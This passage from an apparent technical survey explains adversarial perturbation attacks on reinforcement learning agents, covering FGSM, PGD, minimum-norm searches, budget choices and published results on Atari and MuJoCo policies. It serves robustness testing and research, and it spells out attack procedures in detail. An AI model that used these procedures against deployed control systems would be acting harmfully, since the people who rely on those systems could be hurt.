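The ℓ1 solution above would move a single input by 28, but a pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues therefore push the most influential input to its minimum or maximum, then do the same to the next most influential, until the budget runs out. Turning a black pixel white uses 1 unit of the budget, so ε = 0.001 allows about 28 such changes, or one input in a thousand. In the example with normally distributed gradients, this limit reduces the ℓ1 gain from 120 to about 100 if every chosen pixel can move across the full range. The gain is a little smaller if many of them start grey.

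The linear approximation is a more serious limitation. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but at the same ε the ℓ1 attack changes some pixels by up to 1,000 times as much as the ℓ∞ attack does, so the predicted gain may be far from the actual one.

In Pong, an ℓ1 attack by Huang and colleagues on a DQN agent added a fake ball below the real one. The agent had chosen a good action on the clean frames, but with the fake ball present it missed the real ball and lost the point. A person would also see the fake ball and might be fooled by it. Tests with a small ℓ∞ budget are usually meant to show whether a policy reacts to changes a person would ignore, and a low return under an attack like this one does not show that.

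Sparse attacks can work even without gradients. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), the attacker could see only the policy's inputs and its action probabilities. Changing 0.01 per cent of the input, or about three pixel values in a standard stack of four frames, significantly degraded all four Breakout policies tested.

### Rounding to 8 bits

Rounding to 8 bits moves each pixel value to the nearest grey level, and neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. If the original pixel was exactly on a level, rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap, or about 0.00196.

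A perturbation of 0.001 vanishes if the software rounds the frame to 8-bit values after the attack and before the policy reads it. Huang and colleagues point out that their perturbed frames at this budget are identical to the originals in 8-bit encoding, although the perturbations often cut the return by half or more. The perturbations that Sun and colleagues used to compare losses, with budgets of 0.0002 to 0.001, would vanish too. These attacks require access to the observation after it is converted to floating-point numbers, so someone who can only tamper with the screen or with stored image files cannot carry them out.

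Rounding can also enlarge a perturbation. A change of 0.002 is slightly more than half a level, so it rounds up to one level and nearly doubles. A change of 0.01 is 2.55 levels and grows to three, or 0.0118, while a change of 0.005 shrinks to one level. Budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and so on are the simplest choice for a policy that reads 8-bit frames.

The matched ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets remain usable at ε = 0.001 because the attacker can concentrate the change on fewer inputs. The ℓ1 budget, a total change of 28.2, allows about 7,200 changes of one grey level, which covers a quarter of the inputs in a stack. The ℓ2 budget, a length of 0.168, allows about 1,835. The attacker has to change inputs by whole grey levels, though, because the ℓ2 formula spreads the change over all inputs and rounding would erase most of it.

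Shrinking a frame to 84 by 84 averages neighbouring pixels and can leave values between two grey levels. If the software rounds only after the attack, a shift of 0.001 moves roughly a quarter of these values to a different level. To check whether a small perturbation reaches the policy, a tester should compare the arrays that enter the network with and without the attack.

### Budgets in published tests

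Most Atari studies use the ℓ∞ norm, but their budgets and input formats vary. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) used budgets up to 0.01 to compare attacks, and added 0.02 and 0.05 to test defended agents. The table gives some published budgets in grey levels, along with the matched ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets.

| Study | Inputs | ε | Grey levels | ε√d | εd |
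|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kos and Song | 42 × 42 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Kos and Song | 42 × 42 | 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.21 | 8.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 84 × 84 × 4 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 84 × 84 | 1/255 | 1 | 0.33 | 28 |
| Tekgul and colleagues | 84 × 84 × 4 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 282 |
| Tekgul and colleagues | 84 × 84 × 4 | 0.05 | 13 | 8.4 | 1,411 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64 × 64 × 3 | 24/255 | 24 | 10.4 | 1,157 |

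The last column is the most useful for comparing ℓ∞ attacks on inputs of different sizes, because the linear gain is proportional to εd if the gradients have the same average size. By this measure, Zhang and colleagues' budget of 1/255 on a single frame is about equal to 0.001 on a stack of four, although ε is nearly four times as large. Kos and Song's budget of 0.001 is one sixteenth of Huang's. The comparison is rough, because networks with fewer inputs may have larger gradients per input.

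A budget of 1/255 is a common reference point, probably because it is the smallest uniform change that survives rounding. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their Atari agents at this budget in 2020, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* still used it for a PGD baseline on Pong in 2025.

Wang and colleagues chose a budget of 24/255, nearly a tenth of the pixel range, for DreamerV3 because much smaller budgets barely degraded the agent's performance and a larger one would have made the perturbation obvious. On their walking task, MAD perturbations of this size lowered structural similarity, a measure of how alike the clean and perturbed frames look, from 1 to 0.75.

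One way to set an upper limit on the size of a perturbation is to compare it with random noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) used an ℓ2 budget for each game small enough that Gaussian noise of the same length did little harm. In six games, the noise lowered the agent's score by between 3 and 8 per cent of the gap between its normal score and the score from always taking the worst action. If a perturbation of the same length does much more damage, the difference must come from its direction.

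Kos and Song added noise to the input of a Pong agent whose input is one small frame. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the return, while noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced it, which suggests that the threshold for such an agent lies between these values. Their noise only brightened pixels, so noise that also darkens them might have a different threshold.

Some studies give only an ℓ2 budget. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, limits the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation, including on Atari games. Dividing an ℓ2 budget by √d gives the matching ε. For a stack of four frames, a budget of 1 corresponds to a typical change of 0.006 per input. The same budget also allows the attacker to turn one black pixel white, so the converted ε is not an upper limit on the change to any pixel.

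### Projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean observation staying valid up to the edge of the budget. Huang and colleagues argue that this often works because deep networks tend to be piecewise linear, with surprisingly large pieces. A larger budget takes the observation across more pieces, which makes the first gradient less reliable. PGD recomputes the gradient along the way. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, K steps and a step size α, PGD works as follows.

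1. Record the action that the victim prefers on the true observation x.
2. Set x̂ to x, or to a random point within ε of it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x̂.
4. Move every input of x̂ by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Clip every input to between x − ε and x + ε. This is the projection.
6. Clip every input to between 0 and 1.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there have been K steps, then give x̂ to the victim.

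Step 6 keeps the perturbation within the budget, because x is within the pixel range and clipping can only move x̂ closer to x. The step weakens the attack in games with a black background, where it cancels half of the possible changes to a background pixel. Wang and colleagues include this step, but Zhang and colleagues' formula for their DQN attack limits only the distance from x, so a literal implementation could produce pixel values below 0 or above 1.

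For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself in step 4. If the perturbation exceeds the budget, step 5 scales it back to that length.

The step size determines how much of the budget the attack can use. Zhang and colleagues start at the clean observation and use α = ε/K, so K steps can never exceed the budget and projection is unnecessary. But an input reaches the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With ten steps, one step in the opposite direction leaves it at 0.8ε. A step size of 2ε/K lets inputs reach ε in half the steps and leaves the rest to correct earlier steps in the wrong direction, but it requires projection.

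Wang and colleagues divide the gradient by its root mean square instead of taking its sign, so inputs with larger gradients move further in each step.

PGD on the KL divergence requires a random start. Random starts also allow restarts, in which the attacker runs PGD from several random points and keeps the perturbation that gives the highest loss or causes the action with the lowest Q-value.

Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and using R restarts multiplies the total number of passes by R. Tekgul and colleagues measured 1.3 milliseconds per FGSM perturbation against a DQN agent in Pong and 2.1 milliseconds against PPO, on a 2016 graphics card. If every PGD step took as long, ten steps would take 13 milliseconds for DQN and 21 for PPO. Pong produces a new frame every 17 milliseconds, so an attacker working in real time would have little or no time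 to spare.

A tester can pause the emulator, so only the total computing time matters. Kos and Song's episodes of Pong lasted about 1,250 frames. At 1.3 milliseconds per step, fifty such episodes would take about 14 minutes with ten-step PGD and a little over an hour with fifty steps. Both are short compared with training, which took Zhang and colleagues about 15 hours for each vanilla DQN agent.

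More steps usually raise the loss but don't always lower the return. *RoAd-RL* compares single-step FGSM with multi-step PGD on LunarLander, a landing task with eight inputs, and summarises the return over a range of budgets in a score where 1 means no drop in return. DQN scored 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD, so the single step did more damage. The paper suggests that one step is enough to reach a region where the agent acts differently. That explains why FGSM works, but not why PGD did less damage. One possible reason is that the action that raises the loss most is not the most harmful one.

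Zhang and colleagues increased the number of attack steps from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari agents, and the return did not fall further. Their results table also includes an earlier defense, tested under a four-step attack, while their own agents were tested under ten steps, so a higher return for the earlier defense would not show that it was better.

### Momentum

PGD can waste steps if the gradient's sign keeps switching. Momentum reduces this problem by averaging over earlier steps:

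v ← μv + g / ‖g‖₁,  x̂ ← x̂ + α sign(v)

Here v starts at zero, and μ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how long earlier gradients influence the steps. With μ = 0, the method is ordinary PGD. Nesterov momentum computes each gradient slightly ahead of x̂ in the accumulated direction. Korkmaz proposed an attack on reinforcement learning policies using Nesterov momentum in 2020. Momentum adds almost no computing time, since each step still needs only one gradient.

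An attacker can also start each search from the previous frame's perturbation. Consecutive frames look much alike, so a good perturbation for one is often a good start for the next. Wang and colleagues start this way and then average the old and new perturbations. More averaging makes the perturbation steadier but slightly weaker.

Kos and Song computed a perturbation every tenth frame and reused it for the next nine. At ε = 0.001, this attack was as effective as computing a new perturbation for every frame, with a tenth as many perturbations to compute. Perturbing only every tenth frame and leaving the others clean was not very effective. Both results come from one A3C agent in Pong.

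### Searching for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and maximise the loss. Schott and colleagues contrast this with the reverse problem, which is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output. For a DQN agent, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) states it as follows:

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ₚ subject to argmaxₐ Q(x̂, a) ≠ argmaxₐ Q(x, a)

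Suppose the preferred action's Q-value exceeds another action's by G, and let h be the gradient, with respect to the input frames, of the other action's Q-value minus the preferred action's. If the Q-values are linear in the input, the smallest perturbation in the L2 norm that closes the gap is G h / ‖h‖₂², which has length G / ‖h‖₂. DeepFool, an attack from image classification, repeats this step until the network's choice changes.

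In the earlier example with three actions, B trailed A by 0.1 and C trailed A by 5.0, and a perturbation of size ε could change either gap by at most 1,000 × ε. If that sensitivity is spread evenly over the 28,224 inputs, ‖h‖₂ is about 5.95. Switching to B then takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.017, and switching to C takes one of about 0.84. A minimum-norm attack therefore switches the action to B, even if the budget allows the far more harmful switch to C.

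The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise c · J(x̂) + ‖x̂ − x‖₂²

J has to fall as the victim gets closer to changing its action. A suitable choice is the preferred action's score minus the next-highest score, or zero once another action scores higher. The victim keeps its action if c is too small, and the perturbation may be longer than necessary if c is too large, so the attacker tries several values, with many gradient steps for each. At the speed Tekgul and colleagues measured, a search with 1,000 passes would take about 1.3 seconds per frame, or 27 minutes for an episode of 1,250 frames.

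The elastic-net attack adds an ℓ1 term:

minimise c · J(x̂) + λ₁‖x̂ − x‖₁ + λ₂‖x̂ − x‖₂²

The squared term in the elastic-net attack barely penalizes changes that are already tiny, while the ℓ1 term pushes equally on changes of every size and so reduces many small ones to exactly zero. Korkmaz (2022) notes that the resulting perturbation is sparser than a Carlini-Wagner perturbation of similar ℓ2 length. When both methods computed a new perturbation for every state, scaled to the same length, each did more damage than the other in three of the six games. The difference was largest in TimePilot, where the elastic-net attack lowered the agent's score by 82 per cent of the gap between its normal and worst scores, and Carlini-Wagner lowered it by 33 per cent.

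The scaling matters because a minimum-norm attack stops just past the point where two actions are tied. That is enough to change a DQN agent's choice, but a policy that samples its actions would still pick the original action nearly as often as the other one. Korkmaz (2022) uses the attack only to find a direction, then moves the observation a fixed distance in that direction, which can take the observation well past the tie.

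A perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm can still change individual pixels by a lot. Korkmaz (2021) therefore kept only perturbations that changed the action and moved every pixel by less than 1/255. The search found such perturbations even for agents trained to resist changes of up to that size. A minimum-norm search works well for measuring how close individual states are to a change of action, while PGD is more practical for measuring the return over whole episodes.

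### Old frames in the stack

Huang and colleagues' formulas perturb the whole stack of frames, so the attacker rewrites the three older frames at every step. Tekgul and colleagues object that this requires write access to the agent's memory, and that an attacker with such access would not need subtle perturbations because they could ruin the agent's performance by overwriting the memory.

The objection to perturbing the whole stack is sound for judging a realistic threat, but less so for a stress test. Suppose the attacker perturbs only the newest frame, and each perturbed frame stays in the stack. Every frame in the stack is then within ε of its true version, so an attacker with access to the whole stack could have produced the same input. With a perfect search, the whole-stack attack therefore reaches at least as high a loss at every step, which makes it the more cautious test of a policy.

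*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) restricts the attacker to the newest frame. As a baseline, it adapts the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues by taking the gradient with respect to that frame alone, which leaves 7,056 inputs. If all four frames have equally large gradients, each new perturbation has a quarter of the linear gain of a perturbation to the whole stack. The older perturbations remain in the stack and may still have some effect, but the attacker computed them for earlier situations and a different position in the stack.

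CopyCAT uses one precomputed pattern, or mask, for each action the attacker may want to cause. Hussenot and colleagues compute each mask with only the newest frame masked and the older frames clean. During an attack, the agent's memory fills with masked frames, so the masks have to work under conditions different from those they were computed for.

Tekgul and colleagues also compute perturbations in advance and add them to frames as they arrive, before the agent stores them. One version uses a different pattern for each of the four positions in the stack, and another uses the same pattern for all four. If successive stacks overlap, each frame moves back one position at every decision with its pattern, so the position-specific patterns no longer match their positions. Using the same pattern for all four avoids this mismatch. Adding a stored pattern takes 0.027 milliseconds.

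Several well-known results come from agents that don't use a frame stack. Kos and Song's A3C agent and the DQN agents of Zhang and colleagues received one frame at a time, so the newest frame was the whole observation. DreamerV3 also receives single frames, but it keeps an internal summary of the past that earlier perturbations can affect. Wang and colleagues, whose attacker cannot edit this summary directly, argue that frame-by-frame attacks on DreamerV3 are weak partly because the summary dilutes isolated perturbations.

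Whether old frames stay perturbed depends on where a tester's code applies the attack. If the code perturbs each frame before stacking, the perturbation stays in the stack until the frame drops out. If it perturbs a copy of the finished stack, the next step starts again from clean frames. Perturbing only the newest frame of such a copy makes the attack weaker than either real case, because the older frames become clean again, whereas frames from a tampered camera would stay perturbed. A tester can check which version is running by saving the network's inputs at two consecutive decisions. If perturbations persist, the newest frame of the first input appears one position further back in the second, with exactly the same pixel values.

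## What the attacks do to Atari agents trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO

Atari agents trained without defences often lose almost all of their normal score when an attacker changes each pixel by one grey level. Differences between agents, games and training algorithms tend to be clearer with even smaller changes.

A return means little unless the reader knows how low scores can go in that game. In Pong, the first side to reach 21 points wins, so the return ranges from −21 to 21. In many other Atari games, an agent that presses buttons at random still collects some points. Mnih and colleagues' 2013 study of DQN reported average random-play scores of −20.4 in Pong, 1.2 in Breakout, 110 in Seaquest, 157 in Q*bert and 179 in Space Invaders. An attacked agent that scores 150 in Space Invaders is playing no better than random, even though its return is well above zero.

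### The 2017 tests on four games

Huang and colleagues trained DQN, A3C and TRPO agents for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They chose the games for variety. Pong has one ball and one opponent, while Chopper Command and Space Invaders have several enemies. All the agents had the same network, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units, so the architecture cannot explain why one algorithm's agents lost more than another's. Each action, including a mistaken one, lasted for four frames of the game.

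For each of the 12 combinations of game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80 per cent of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. Only one A3C policy for Seaquest qualified, so the study attacked at most 34 policies. Choosing strong policies makes sense because an agent that already plays badly has little return to lose, but it also means that some comparisons between algorithms depend on very few training runs.

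Huang and colleagues found that relatively small perturbations significantly lowered the return in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases, FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Their text gives no more exact result, because they published the returns only as curves against ε. DQN agents suffered most, especially from ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also lowered returns, though by less.

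A 50% drop in return is hard to interpret in Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. If the return falls from 21 to 10.5, the agent still beats its opponent by about ten points per game. If it falls to 0, halfway between the best and worst scores, the agent wins about as many points as it loses. In Space Invaders, an agent that drops from 1,000 to 500 has lost more than half of its advantage over random play.

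The study also cannot separate the effect of using DQN from the effect of training experience, which may have been different for the DQN agents. The TRPO agents trained for 2,000 iterations of 100,000 steps and the A3C agents for 200 iterations of a million steps, or 200 million steps in both cases. Huang and colleagues report only that the DQN agents trained for two days.

### Gradients against random noise

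Any disturbance of the same size might lower the return as much as a gradient attack does, so a lower return alone does not prove that the gradient matters. Kos and Song tested this by comparing FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent in Pong. They trained the agent until it had earned the best possible reward for a number of episodes, froze its weights, and then perturbed every frame with one or the other. FGSM had a budget of 0.001 or 0.005, and the noise was drawn uniformly for each pixel between 0 and 0.02 or between 0 and 0.05.

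The noise was much larger than the FGSM perturbations. Uniform noise between 0 and β has a root-mean-square size of β/√3, so even the weaker noise, which did little harm, had a size of 0.012, while FGSM succeeded at 0.001. By this measure, the gradient made the perturbation at least 11 times as effective. The factor may be larger, because Kos and Song did not search for the smallest FGSM budget that works.

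The attack also needed only about 125 gradients per episode, because each perturbation remained effective on the next nine frames. When the attacker left the other frames clean, perturbing about 120 frames in which the agent expected a high return did much more damage than perturbing 125 evenly spaced ones.

This agent takes a single 42 by 42 frame as input, so a budget of 0.001 allows only a sixteenth of the total change that it allowed in Huang and colleagues' study. A3C's advantage over DQN in that study therefore does not make A3C agents safe, even at very small budgets.

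### A map of the actions around one frame

Kos and Song also examined why such a small step is enough. They mapped the actions that the agent would choose for inputs close to a single frame x.

1. They computed the FGSM perturbation of x at a budget of 0.001 and scaled it to length 1, which gave a direction d₁.
2. They chose a random direction d₂ of length 1 at right angles to d₁.
3. They formed the inputs x + ud₁ + vd₂ for a range of values of u and v.
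4. They sampled the policy seven times at each input and coloured the point by the most common action.

The original frame is at the centre of the map, and the FGSM-perturbed frame is 0.042 (0.001 × √1,764) to one side on the map's scale. Kos and Song found that the map was divided into many fragments, with different actions at points close together. A simple boundary between moving up and moving down would have produced two or three large regions.

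Pong's duplicate actions could have caused this pattern, since a switch between two versions of "up" changes the map's colour without affecting play. Kos and Song therefore merged the six actions into up, down and nothing, but the map remained fragmented.

If other frames have similar maps, a larger perturbation is not necessarily more harmful. Going further in the same direction may leave a region where the agent moves the wrong way and enter one where it moves the right way again. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a larger attack budget sometimes raised the agents' return, which is consistent with this. Because an attacker can always use less than the full budget, such a rise means that the search missed a better perturbation.

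The map is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only one frame and two directions out of 1,764. The sampling also adds some fragmentation. When the policy gives two actions probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, the less likely one still wins a vote of seven samples 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. Some of the small fragments may therefore come from sampling in areas where two actions were almost equally probable. A map of the most probable action, with no sampling, would show whether they do.

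Fragmentation is also a poor measure of robustness. After Kos and Song retrained the agent on inputs perturbed with noise or FGSM, it resisted FGSM better, but its map seemed even more fragmented.

### DQN agents at a budget of one grey level

Zhang and colleagues tested DQN agents under a stronger attack in 2020, using PGD with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Their agents used Double DQN with prioritised experience replay, which trains more often on the transitions that the network predicts worst. Each agent trained for 6 million frames and received a single 84 by 84 frame as its observation. The average returns of the vanilla agents over fifty episodes were:

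- **Pong:** 21.0 without an attack and −21.0 with it
- **Freeway:** 34.0 without an attack and 0.0 with it
- **BankHeist:** 1,308 without an attack and 56 with it

The Pong agent won all 1,050 points in its fifty clean games and lost all 1,050 in its fifty attacked games. In Freeway, where the player earns a point each time it guides a chicken across a road, the attacked agent never scored. Under attack, the BankHeist agent kept about 4 per cent of its normal return.

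In RoadRunner, the fourth game, even an agent that had trained with half of its frames under attack saw its return fall from 22,944 to 14. Sun and colleagues attacked a vanilla DQN agent in the same game using the cross-entropy loss and an eighth of this budget, and that agent kept more than a third of its return.

Zhang and colleagues did not include random noise in their Atari results, but noise of one grey level is unlikely to explain such losses, because Kos and Song's agent tolerated noise of up to five grey levels on a smaller frame. The spread that Zhang and colleagues report is the variation between episodes, so it does not show how much the result would change if they retrained the agent from other starting weights.

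A budget of 1/255 is large for a vanilla DQN agent. In Pong, Sun and colleagues' DQN agent already had a return of −10 at about a twentieth of that budget. At 1/255, vanilla DQN agents score at or near the minimum, so the test can show that an agent is fragile but not which of two fragile agents is worse. Ranking them also requires tests at smaller budgets.

### PPO, TRPO and actor-critic agents in later tests

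Neither of the 2017 attack studies included PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced later that year. In Pong, PPO does no better than DQN against perturbations of one grey level (1/255). *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that PGD at this budget cut a vanilla PPO agent's return from 21 to −21 in all ten runs. The observation was again a single frame. Wang and colleagues' DreamerV3 agent was far less sensitive and kept a positive return in Pong at a budget 24 times as large.

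He and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of algorithms. They attacked DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in the four games from Huang and colleagues' 2017 study, plus Breakout and Q*bert. The network and the stack of four frames also match that study's, so the tests nearly repeat it with PPO added.

The budget is different and less certain. He and colleagues limit the perturbations of their own attack in Atari to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, but give no separate limit for FGSM. If the same limit applies, the typical change is 0.009 per input, or 2.3 grey levels, which is nine times Huang's budget of 0.001. Their version of FGSM may also be stronger than the ordinary one. They attribute its running time to computing gradients over multiple steps, which would make it closer to PGD.

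The attacks sharply reduced the returns of agents trained with all four algorithms. In Pong, average returns fell from about 20 or 21 to between −19.6 and −20.5. In Breakout, the agents kept between 8 and 10 per cent of their normal returns, with DQN at 9.6 per cent and PPO at 9.5 per cent. In Chopper Command, they kept between 11 and 13 per cent.

DQN's disadvantage has therefore mostly disappeared in these games. This is consistent with the 2017 finding, because a large enough perturbation ruins every agent, and differences in fragility can only appear with smaller ones.

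The attacked Breakout agents lost about nine tenths of their return but kept some ability to play, which the percentage alone doesn't show. They still scored between 34 and 41, roughly 30 times the average for random play. In Pong, all four agents ended up within a point of the random average.

The results for the other three games are less certain. In Q*bert and Space Invaders, the average returns under FGSM are the same to two decimal places whether the attacker used the victim's own weights or a substitute policy. The same is true of A3C, TRPO and PPO in Seaquest. Two different attacks would almost never agree so closely, so one set of numbers is probably a copy of the other. In Pong, where the numbers differ, FGSM computed on a substitute policy left every agent with a return above 18.

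PPO's normal score for Q*bert is also wrong in at least one place, since it appears as both 2,459 and 24,584. The difference matters because the attacked agent's return of 210 is 9 per cent of the lower score but less than 1 per cent of the higher one. The reported standard deviations are also surprisingly small. The DQN agent in Q*bert has a standard deviation of 2.35 on an average of 17,891, whereas Atari returns often vary by hundreds or thousands of points between episodes.

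The Space Invaders result has some independent support. PPO's return fell from 1,653 to 149 under FGSM in tests by He and colleagues, and Qiaoben and colleagues' PPO agent scored 172 under PGD with the KL divergence. Both scores are slightly below the 179 that Mnih and colleagues reported for random play, so it is plausible that the attack removes the agent's skill, even if the exact number is wrong.

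The evidence on actor-critic agents is less consistent than the evidence on DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a vanilla DQN agent did very badly under PGD at 1/255, while a vanilla A3C agent held up well. This agrees with Huang's ranking of the two algorithms. But Kos and Song's A3C agent failed in Pong at 0.001, and He's A3C agent also failed there, though probably at a larger budget than Oikarinen's. Sun and colleagues also seriously damaged the performance of A2C agents, for example in Seaquest.

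These results suggest that actor-critic agents can be harder to attack than DQN agents in the same game, but the algorithm alone does not protect them. A high return for an A3C agent under attack may not mean the agent is robust, because an attack on a very confident softmax policy can fail for purely numerical reasons.

Gradient attacks also work on pixel games outside Atari. He and colleagues tested DQN and PPO agents in Google Football, a simulated football match, using stacks of four frames of 72 by 96 pixels. They limited their own attack to an ℓ2 norm of 2.0, a typical change of about three grey levels to each input value. White-box FGSM lowered the returns of both agents, and gradient attacks often made the player with the ball lose control of it. A small error in movement can give the opponent the ball, so the attacker doesn't need to make the agent do anything obviously strange.

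### Comparing returns between studies

The table lists results with reasonably reliable returns both with and without an attack. All the attacks use the victim's own gradients. The budget for He and colleagues is the limit stated for their own attack.

| Game | Algorithm | Attack | Budget | Return before | Return after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | Cross-entropy | ℓ∞, 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | Sun and colleagues |
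| Pong | DQN | PGD, 10 steps | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 21.0 | −21.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pong | PPO | PGD | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 21.0 | −21.0 | *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* |
| Pong | DQN | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 19.8 | −20.3 | He and colleagues |
| Pong | A3C | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 21.0 | −20.4 | He and colleagues |
| Pong | TRPO | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 20.6 | −20.5 | He and colleagues |
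| Pong | PPO | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 21.0 | −19.6 | He and colleagues |
| Breakout | DQN | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 356 | 34 | He and colleagues |
| Breakout | A3C | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 385 | 35 | He and colleagues |
| Breakout | TRPO | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 416 | 35 | He and colleagues |
| Breakout | PPO | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 427 | 41 | He and colleagues |
| Chopper Command | DQN | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 3,556 | 401 | He and colleagues |
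| Chopper Command | A3C | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 3,864 | 468 | He and colleagues |
| Chopper Command | TRPO | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 3,615 | 470 | He and colleagues |
| Chopper Command | PPO | FGSM | ℓ2, 1.5 | 3,843 | 469 | He and colleagues |
| Freeway | DQN | PGD, 10 steps | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 34.0 | 0.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| BankHeist | DQN | PGD, 10 steps | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 1,308 | 56 | Zhang and colleagues |
| RoadRunner | DQN | Cross-entropy | ℓ∞, 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | Sun and colleagues |

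The safest comparisons are between He's four algorithms in Breakout or Chopper Command, because the game, network, input and attack are the same. Even there, differences of a few points are weak evidence about the algorithms without results from several training runs. In Pong, the attacked agents all score close to the minimum, so those rows can't be used to rank the algorithms, except perhaps at Sun's much smaller budget.

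Zhang's DQN agent and the PPO agent from the 2025 study both received single frames, and both lost every point in Pong under PGD at 1/255. Neither can withstand that perturbation budget, so finding out which one fails first would require testing both at a series of smaller budgets.

Results for DQN agents from different studies are not interchangeable, even when the game and preprocessing match. The 2025 study used the same image preprocessing as Zhang and colleagues, but its DQN agent scored 680 in BankHeist without an attack, about half as much as Zhang's. In RoadRunner, its agent scored 13,500, compared with 46,278 for Sun's. An agent with a lower score before the attack has fewer points to lose, and it may also rely on different parts of the image.

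The game settings can also differ. Sun and colleagues point out that Zhang's and Oikarinen's agents played in simpler Atari configurations than Sun's did, so a larger drop in Sun's results could come from a harder version of the game rather than a stronger attack. Repeating one of these tests requires matching both the emulator settings and the budget.

The number of episodes can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, the DQN agent without an attack scored exactly 680 in all ten BankHeist runs and 13,500 in all ten RoadRunner runs. This suggests that the agent and the game were deterministic, so each run repeated the same episode and ten runs gave no more information than one. Random starting positions or occasional random actions would make the average more meaningful.

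A tester can put games with different scoring on a common scale by dividing the lost return by the largest loss that was possible:

share lost = (return before − return after) / (return before − floor)

The floor in Pong is −21, so Sun's DQN agent lost 31 of a possible 42 points, or 74 per cent, at a budget of 0.0002. With a floor of zero, Sun's RoadRunner agent lost 63 per cent at 0.0005 and Zhang's BankHeist agent lost 96 per cent at 1/255. If random play is the floor instead, He's PPO agent lost 91 per cent in Breakout. Losses measured against random play can exceed 100 per cent, because an attacked agent may play worse than a random one.

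The same scale gives a better comparison of two agents than a single return at 1/255. The tester runs the attack at several budgets, for example doubling from 0.0002 up to 1/255, and records the smallest one at which each agent loses half of its possible return. Perturbations smaller than half a grey level must be added after any 8-bit rounding, and the attack must use the same loss, number of steps and frame format for both agents. This takes five or six sets of episodes per agent instead of one, which is still little work compared with training.

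## Attacking the state inputs of continuous-control policies

A policy for a simulated walker outputs a real number for each motor, so an attacker has no top-ranked action to displace. In Pong, a perturbation either changes the button the agent presses or has no effect, whereas in a walking task almost any perturbation changes the motor commands slightly. The walker may recover from that change, or it may fall many steps later. Some attacks on continuous actions are designed to cause a large change in the action, and others to cause a harmful one.

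The usual test tasks come from MuJoCo. Hopper (a single leg), Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid reward a simulated body mainly for moving forwards. InvertedPendulum gives one point for each time step that a cart keeps a pole upright. Reacher subtracts points for the distance between the tip of an arm and a target.

With so few inputs, a gradient attack has less of an advantage over random noise. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights of equal magnitude. Uniform noise between −ε and ε on each input shifts the output by a random amount. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the output shifts it by √(3d) times the standard deviation of that amount. This factor is 291 for an Atari frame stack, 34 for the 376 inputs of Humanoid and 7 for the 17 inputs of Walker2d. Comparing attacks with random noise is therefore even more important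 here than in Atari games.

### Budgets in standard deviations

Most studies use the ℓ∞ norm and measure ε in standard deviations of each input. For their DDPG agents, Zhang and colleagues measured these standard deviations on the vanilla policy without an attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, added HalfCheetah and a new budget for Ant. The usual budgets are:

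| Environment | Inputs | Motor commands | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 0.15 (0.2 for DDPG) |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 0.075 |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Reacher | 11 | 2 | 1.5 |

The largest budget is 30 times the smallest, so the table cannot be used to rank tasks by fragility. Reacher's budget is large enough to make the arm appear to be in a completely different position. A low return in Reacher therefore does not show that the policy is sensitive to small errors.

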